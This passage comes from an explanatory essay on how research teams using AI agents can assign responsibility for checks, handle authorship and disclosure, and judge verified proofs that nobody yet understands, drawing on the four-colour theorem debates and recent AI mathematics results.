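| Text of the paper | Fourth agent and all three authors | Compared every number with the output files | Student |
| Passing data from one part to the next | All of the above | Followed 50 random crashes from the police report to the model | Statistician |

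Readers can learn much more from this table than from three names under a title. They can see that up to 3% of the rejected abstracts might have been wrongly rejected, since 100 checks without an error can't rule that out. They can also see that the formal proof covers the code but not the rule, and whom to ask about the search or the proof. If a critic finds a mistake in the dates, the epidemiologist will have to explain how she missed it, even though the student made the table of dates.

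The table won't make the paper more reliable by itself. If the three authors had only divided the 20 unchecked parts among themselves, the chance that all 20 were right would still be 67%. The table is useful because an empty cell in the third column embarrasses the authors and shows them, before they publish, which part nobody has checked.

Its last row is the easiest to forget. When each person answers for one part, mistakes can arise between the parts without being anybody's fault. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another team read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds. Each team's arithmetic could be right in its own units. Something similar happened when the student supplied records for 40 counties and the statistician's script dropped six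 of them without warning.

Whoever receives a part can usually best check the hand-off, because he knows how he will use it. The statistician knows that his script needs a time of day for each crash, and the student may not. But checking each hand-off isn't enough when an assumption passes through several people's work. Among 20 parts, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs that might conflict, and no team will assign a person to each. Following a few dozen cases through the whole process tests many of these connections together. If the six counties had contributed 10% of the crashes, the chance that none of 50 random crashes came from them would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. By following 50 crashes, the statistician would almost certainly have noticed that some were missing from the model.

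One person should therefore answer for the hand-offs as a whole. This person doesn't need to understand every part, but must be able to stop the paper if the cases they follow give wrong results.

### Authorship and disclosure rules

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which don't allow an AI to be an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, took the same view in 2023. The medical editors' rules about human authors are more useful than this ban for deciding who answers for a paper.

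The editors expect each author to make a substantial contribution, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. They explain that being accountable means making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about any part. They also expect each author to know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts. The epidemiologist can meet both conditions even though she can't read the code, and the table above would help her to do so.

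OpenAI published its manuscripts in its own repository, so they didn't have to pass journal review first. Instead, the company drew on advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study that OpenAI helped set up in September. AGMAI published its recommendations a week before the release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* describe several of them, and Woit quotes another.

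| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Publish promptly, through academic channels | Published in its own repository; still looking at alternatives hosted by the community |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| Disclose the prompts | Did so for ten results at most |
| Disclose the computing time | Gave an average for all results |
| Provide formal proofs where possible | Did so for about 42% of the main results |
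| Stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models | Published the results of such tests |

Sources disagree about the prompts. Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the proofs, while Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't release them. As for the last row, at least one of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September, before the group had made its recommendations, so OpenAI may have finished much of the testing by then. OpenAI followed most of the recommendations only in part, but it did publish formal proofs and the number of problems it had tried, so Woit is too harsh when he thinks that it ignored them completely.

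Engadget also reports that AGMAI confirmed the results. But according to Mediafax, the group said its involvement did not validate them and that the mathematical community would have to examine them. The group also left the community to judge how well OpenAI had followed its advice. Readers can easily mistake a respected adviser's name for approval, so advisers should state exactly what they looked at.

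Disclosure rules help outsiders check a result, while authorship rules establish who answers for it. If OpenAI published every prompt, outsiders could try to repeat the work once the model came out. Until then, Sutherland told Scientific American, people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified. But publishing prompts doesn't commit anyone to dealing with mistakes. OpenAI's revision protocol does, to some extent. The company records corrections as new versions, keeps the old ones public, and says it will withdraw manuscripts it can't fix. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) describes the collection after the first withdrawals as evolving work with a public history of corrections.

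Someone also has to answer for what Lean can't check, including citations. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, each with a formal proof. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A correct formal proof doesn't ensure that credit is given, so a team's table should have a row for citations too.

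A record of decisions can support all these rules. The teams in the 100-minute research sprint had no such record for most of the AI's contributions. A useful entry can be one line long, such as "Student accepted the agent's rule for missing ages on 3 May after reading 40 cases". If the entry were only "approved", a reader could tell who was present but not what they knew.

### What a signature adds

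Suppose a head of department who can't read code or statistics signs the school-hours paper as its guarantor. Her signature is evidence for the 9% figure only if she would be less likely to sign a flawed paper than a sound one. If she signs 95% of both kinds, her signature doesn't make the figure any more likely to be right.

She can do better without learning to code. If she refuses to sign until the statistician shows her the check in each row of the table, she will turn away papers with empty cells. Flawed papers probably have more of these, so her signature would be weak evidence that the paper is sound. She would be vouching that the checks took place, which she can find out, and she should say that this is what her signature means.

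An author may not have checked something even when checking is easy. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial by the two editors of an education journal and their deputy editor. At least nine of its 31 references contained errors such as nonexistent articles or the wrong authors. Anyone with a search engine could have found these errors. The same page reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues analyzed nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

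More signatures can even lead to less checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sole author checks the references 80% of the time, but each of three co-authors does so only 30% of the time because each expects the others to do it. The chance that nobody checks is then 20% for the sole author and 0.7³ ≈ 34% for the three co-authors. To remedy this, the team only has to write one person's name next to the references.

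A signature can be useful later even if it adds no evidence when a paper comes out. Taylor & Francis asked the three editors to account for their references, and retracted the editorial in November 2026 when their answers didn't resolve its concerns. A psychology journal retracted a paper on the effects of AI after its only author refused to share the data. In both cases there was someone to ask, and readers learned something about the work from the lack of a good answer. People who expect such questions also have a reason to check more carefully beforehand, but the rise in invented references suggests that this reason isn't strong enough for many authors.

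The epidemiologist can sign a statement that she read 100 of the rejected abstracts and compared the dates with the school calendars, that the student answers for the code and the statistician for the estimate, and that she will make sure anyone who questions the 9% gets an answer. She shouldn't sign a statement that the whole paper is correct, because she doesn't know that.

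## Does it matter for reliability whether anyone understands the result?

If every check in the school-hours team's table comes out well, the three authors have good grounds for believing the 9% figure, but they may still not know why crashes fell. Teenagers might be sleeping longer, or driving to school after the morning rush instead of during it. Whether a result is true and why it is true are separate questions. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, makes the same distinction for proofs, which can establish that a conclusion follows from accepted assumptions without making clear why it holds. It is less clear whether someone who can't explain why a result is true should be less sure that it is.

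### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers took up this question in the 1970s because of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer's help:

1. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours.
2. Appel and Haken drew up a list of well over a thousand patterns of neighbouring regions, and showed that such a map would have to contain at least one of them.
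3. A computer showed that none of the patterns can occur in a smallest map. One could replace the pattern with a simpler one, colour the resulting smaller map with four colours, and turn that into a four-colouring of the original.
4. So no map needs five colours.

Step 3 of Appel and Haken's proof took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could read through it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Until then, proofs had been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could read them from beginning to end. Readers could accept step 3 only by trusting that the machine and its program had worked properly. That is a claim about the physical world, so mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment.

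Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose genius so impressed his colleagues that they began to accept steps just because he said so. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer was a similar appeal to authority, but an acceptable one because there was good evidence that the computer was reliable. A language model resembles Simon more than Appel and Haken's computer did, because that computer ran a program people had written and could read.

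Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters for finding out whether something is a proof, but that something can be a proof without it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that calculations by hand also depend on empirical assumptions, such as that nobody made a mistake. The proof's later history supports them. A few years after it appeared, a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part worked out by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a formal version that a proof assistant had checked in full.

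### Does a proof have to be read to be believed?

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. The existence of a proof, they said, is not enough. They were objecting to formal proofs that computer programs are correct. They thought such proofs were so long and dull that nobody would read them, let alone reuse them, so people could never come to believe them in this way.

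In one of their examples, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, had proved contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group obtained a proof that agreed with the Americans. Careful reading by motivated experts had failed to find the mistake, and people knew there was one only because the two results conflicted.

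The Riemann hypothesis proof is a counterexample to their prediction, since the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it within a day, before anyone had read it. But a social process was still involved. People had used Mathlib's definitions for years, tried to break Lean's kernel and written competing checkers. This work earned trust in the definitions and checkers, and people then extended that trust to a proof nobody had read. This may even be an improvement, because the older process lets mistakes through. Live Science reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects problems even in some well-known and closely studied proofs.

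### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge gave a different answer to Tymoczko in 1998. He argued that one can know a theorem from a computer proof without first gathering evidence that the computer is reliable:

1. When someone receives an intelligible message that presents something as true, she is entitled to accept it unless she has a reason for doubt. Intelligible messages normally come from a rational source, and rational sources tend towards the truth.
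2. Her eyes bring her the message but aren't part of her reason for believing it. Memory plays a similar role when a mathematician reaches page 50 of a proof and relies on page 3.
3. A computer's output can also be intelligible, and it derives from the reasoning of the people who built and programmed the machine.
4. So she may be entitled to accept the output too, and what she learns needn't be empirical knowledge.

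Burge's argument explains how a mathematician can know the four-colour theorem without being an expert on computer hardware. It helps much less with language models, which produce intelligible text with or without sound reasoning behind it. This weakens the link in step 1. The entitlement also disappears when there is a reason for doubt. Anyone who has heard that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day has a reason to doubt the rest, and so needs evidence again, such as a formal check.

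### What understanding can catch

In 1879, long before Appel and Haken, Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof of the four-colour theorem that anyone could survey. He freed up a colour for a region by swapping two colours along a chain of its neighbours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood noticed that Kempe sometimes needed two swaps at once and that one could spoil the other. Heawood also saw how much of the argument was still valid, and used it to prove that five colours are always enough.

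Heawood found the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem and adapted its method to prove that five colours are enough for every planar map. He could do both because he understood what each of Kempe's colour swaps was supposed to achieve. Knowing only that the proof had passed review would not have been enough. But Kempe's other readers presumably felt that they understood the proof too, so feeling that you understand a result is weak evidence that it is right.

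In empirical research, an explanation is useful because it predicts things that the original analysis didn't test. If later school hours prevent crashes by letting teenagers sleep longer, the new hours should make little difference in July, when schools are closed. If crashes in July also fell by 9%, something else is probably responsible, such as better roads. Rerunning the original code would never reveal this. The epidemiologist could also predict that the effect will be small in a district where teenagers respond to the new hours by going to bed an hour later.

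How much such a check adds depends on how likely the result was to be wrong beforehand. Let e be the chance that it is wrong after all other checks, and u the chance that someone who studies it until she understands it would notice a mistake. If she finds none, the chance that it is wrong falls to

e(1 − u) / (1 − eu).

Suppose u is 80%. If one in five unchecked results is wrong, her study reduces the risk of error from 20% to about 5%. If a formal check has already reduced the risk to one in 10,000, her study reduces it to about one in 50,000, a difference hardly anyone would notice. These figures are invented, but they show why understanding can matter a great deal for one result and very little for another.

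### Verified before anyone understood it

In August 2026, Tao warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. Three months later there was one, Levent Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet, according to Enter.co. Both can be true because mathematicians had to understand only the statement of the hypothesis, not the proof, to trust the check.

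Understanding AI reports that in a second attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a manuscript of about 900 pages without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. According to thezvi, Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has problems. Mathematicians can already rely on Alpöge's theorem, though they can't yet read the argument for it, but they can't yet rely on Masullo's argument, which they can read.

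The number theorist Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in London, has neither advantage. In October, he found that an OpenAI manuscript would simplify his own work. The manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Kim told the *Financial Times* that having the problem solved is good mathematically, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof even now, which puts everything in a strange position. Two Russian summaries of the article, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), report his remarks, and the second adds that nobody had yet verified the proof.

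Kim therefore has more reason than Litt to worry that nobody understands the proof. One of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew also claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, so a mistake is a real possibility. Until somebody produces a formal version, experts can check the proof only by studying it until they understand it. If Kim builds on it before then, he should say in his papers which results depend on it.

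Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, Kim's supervisor, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. If she is right, specialists at least have a starting point for understanding it. Michael Rubinstein has already posted a draft explanation of the methods, unwire.hk reports, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively. In a statement reprinted by ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), the communities that certified the proof wrote that they look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

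Caraiani also said that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is. Her remark was about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to doubt a verified theorem. The same goes for most of Tao's objections. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't their destination. He called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving harmful to mathematics in the long run, according to The Indian Express. Yet in his August essay he accepted that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

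In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav separated reliability from understanding by imagining a machine called PYTHIAGORA that correctly answers any mathematical question. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because proofs contain methods and connections that mathematicians use elsewhere. His complaint can't be about reliability, since he stipulated that the machine is always right. Some people would be glad to have such a machine. Marcus du Sautoy says that AI helped him solve a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

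Not understanding a verified proof limits how people can reuse it. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now drop the assumption without reading Alpöge's code. But someone who wants to apply his method to a different function has to know which of its steps still work. She could ask an AI to try, and Lean would reject an invalid attempt, so her ignorance would waste time but wouldn't lead to a false theorem. Outside mathematics, there is usually no such check. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines construct an image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. It works because such images have a simple structure. An engineer who didn't know this might use it on data without that structure and get a convincing picture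 of something that isn't there.

A formal check can also help people understand a proof. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community in 2020 to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough. About half a year later, they had confirmed its critical part. Scholze said afterwards that the work had taught him what made his own argument succeed.

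### Illusions of understanding

Kempe's readers had a proof they could study and still thought they understood it better than they did. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI will make this mistake more common in science. They describe three illusions:

- *Explanatory depth*: researchers think that they understand something more deeply than they do. The epidemiologist might read an agent's clear summary of the statistical model and feel that she could defend the model herself.
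- *Exploratory breadth*: researchers think that they are considering every testable hypothesis, but they consider only those that suit their AI tools. The team might study crashes because agents can easily count them, and never ask how families rearranged their mornings.
- *Objectivity*: researchers think that an AI has no standpoint, or represents all of them, although its training data and developers give it one. The first agent might favour the kind of study that American journals publish, and the team might take its list of 60 for a neutral one.

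The last two can affect a whole field. If most researchers adopt the same tools, they may create what Messeri and Crockett call a *monoculture*, in which one kind of question or one standpoint crowds out the others. They argue that better models wouldn't fix this, because the problem lies in how people treat the tools. An agent that never invents a reference could make it worse, since people would trust it more.

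The best evidence concerns how well people judge their own understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips lower after trying to write down, step by step, how each one works. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found in 2016 that people thought they understood an invented natural phenomenon better if they had read that scientists could explain it, even without reading the explanation. Messeri and Crockett also cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seem objective, require deliberation or are difficult, and research often has all three features.

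None of these experiments tested whether scientists who use AI misjudge their own understanding. Human experts made Sloman and Rabb's participants overconfident, so the epidemiologist might overestimate her understanding as much after talking to the statistician as after using an AI. An AI may still be a greater risk than a colleague, because it is always available and will produce a fluent explanation of anything, including a wrong result. Researchers would have to test this argument.

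There is some evidence of narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analysed 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-supported research covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. This may be partly because people use AI where data are already plentiful. As for objectivity, the AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues studied agreed with each other much more than with people, as one would expect if they shared a standpoint.

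Others are more hopeful. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can learn why something happens from an opaque model if they have enough independent evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao has said that AI makes his papers "richer and broader", with more graphics, code and reading, although he still does the core of the work with pen and paper. A field can still become narrower even if one author's papers become broader.

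Rozenblit and Keil's method also suggests a quick test. Before the epidemiologist opens the results for July, she can write down what she expects to find and why. If she can't make a prediction, or her prediction is wrong, she didn't understand the result as well as she thought.

### Who will be able to judge the next check?

The check of the Riemann proof was quick partly because mathematicians had been working with the zeta function for 167 years and knew how it should be defined. A proof in a new field may depend on concepts that an AI defined the week before. Lean doesn't check whether a definition captures the intended concept, so someone who knows the subject well has to do that.

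People usually acquire such knowledge by struggling with problems themselves. Tao points out that slow human proofs produce expertise and a record of instructive dead ends, and that AI-assisted proofs can lose both. A polished explanation may not replace either. In his August essay, he describes how apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas show a reader where the author had trouble and where to slow down. An AI can remove these signs, so its text can be hard to learn from even when it is easy to read.

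Young mathematicians may also have fewer problems to learn on. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* retells Tao's account of the mathematician Stadlmann, who published a result about gaps between primes only days before several AI companies announced stronger ones. Argumenty i Fakty reports that 25 leading mathematicians, including Fields medallists, published an open letter in September saying that solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding. According to Vedomosti's summary, they also fear that AI could break the chain by which mathematicians pass on their knowledge.

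Two studies from other fields suggest that using AI can weaken people's skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the groups may have differed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an agent's work. However, a quiz given straight after one short task can't show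 what happens over a career.

A field can safely lose some skills. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, but this hasn't harmed science, because anyone can check a calculator's answer by squaring it. The dangerous skills to lose are those needed for checking, such as recognising a bad definition or knowing that crashes in July are worth investigating. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write all their code. The student could likewise join the records of two or three counties himself before he reads the agent's version. He would be slower than the agent, but he would learn that some counties change their hours in January and know to ask how the code handles them.
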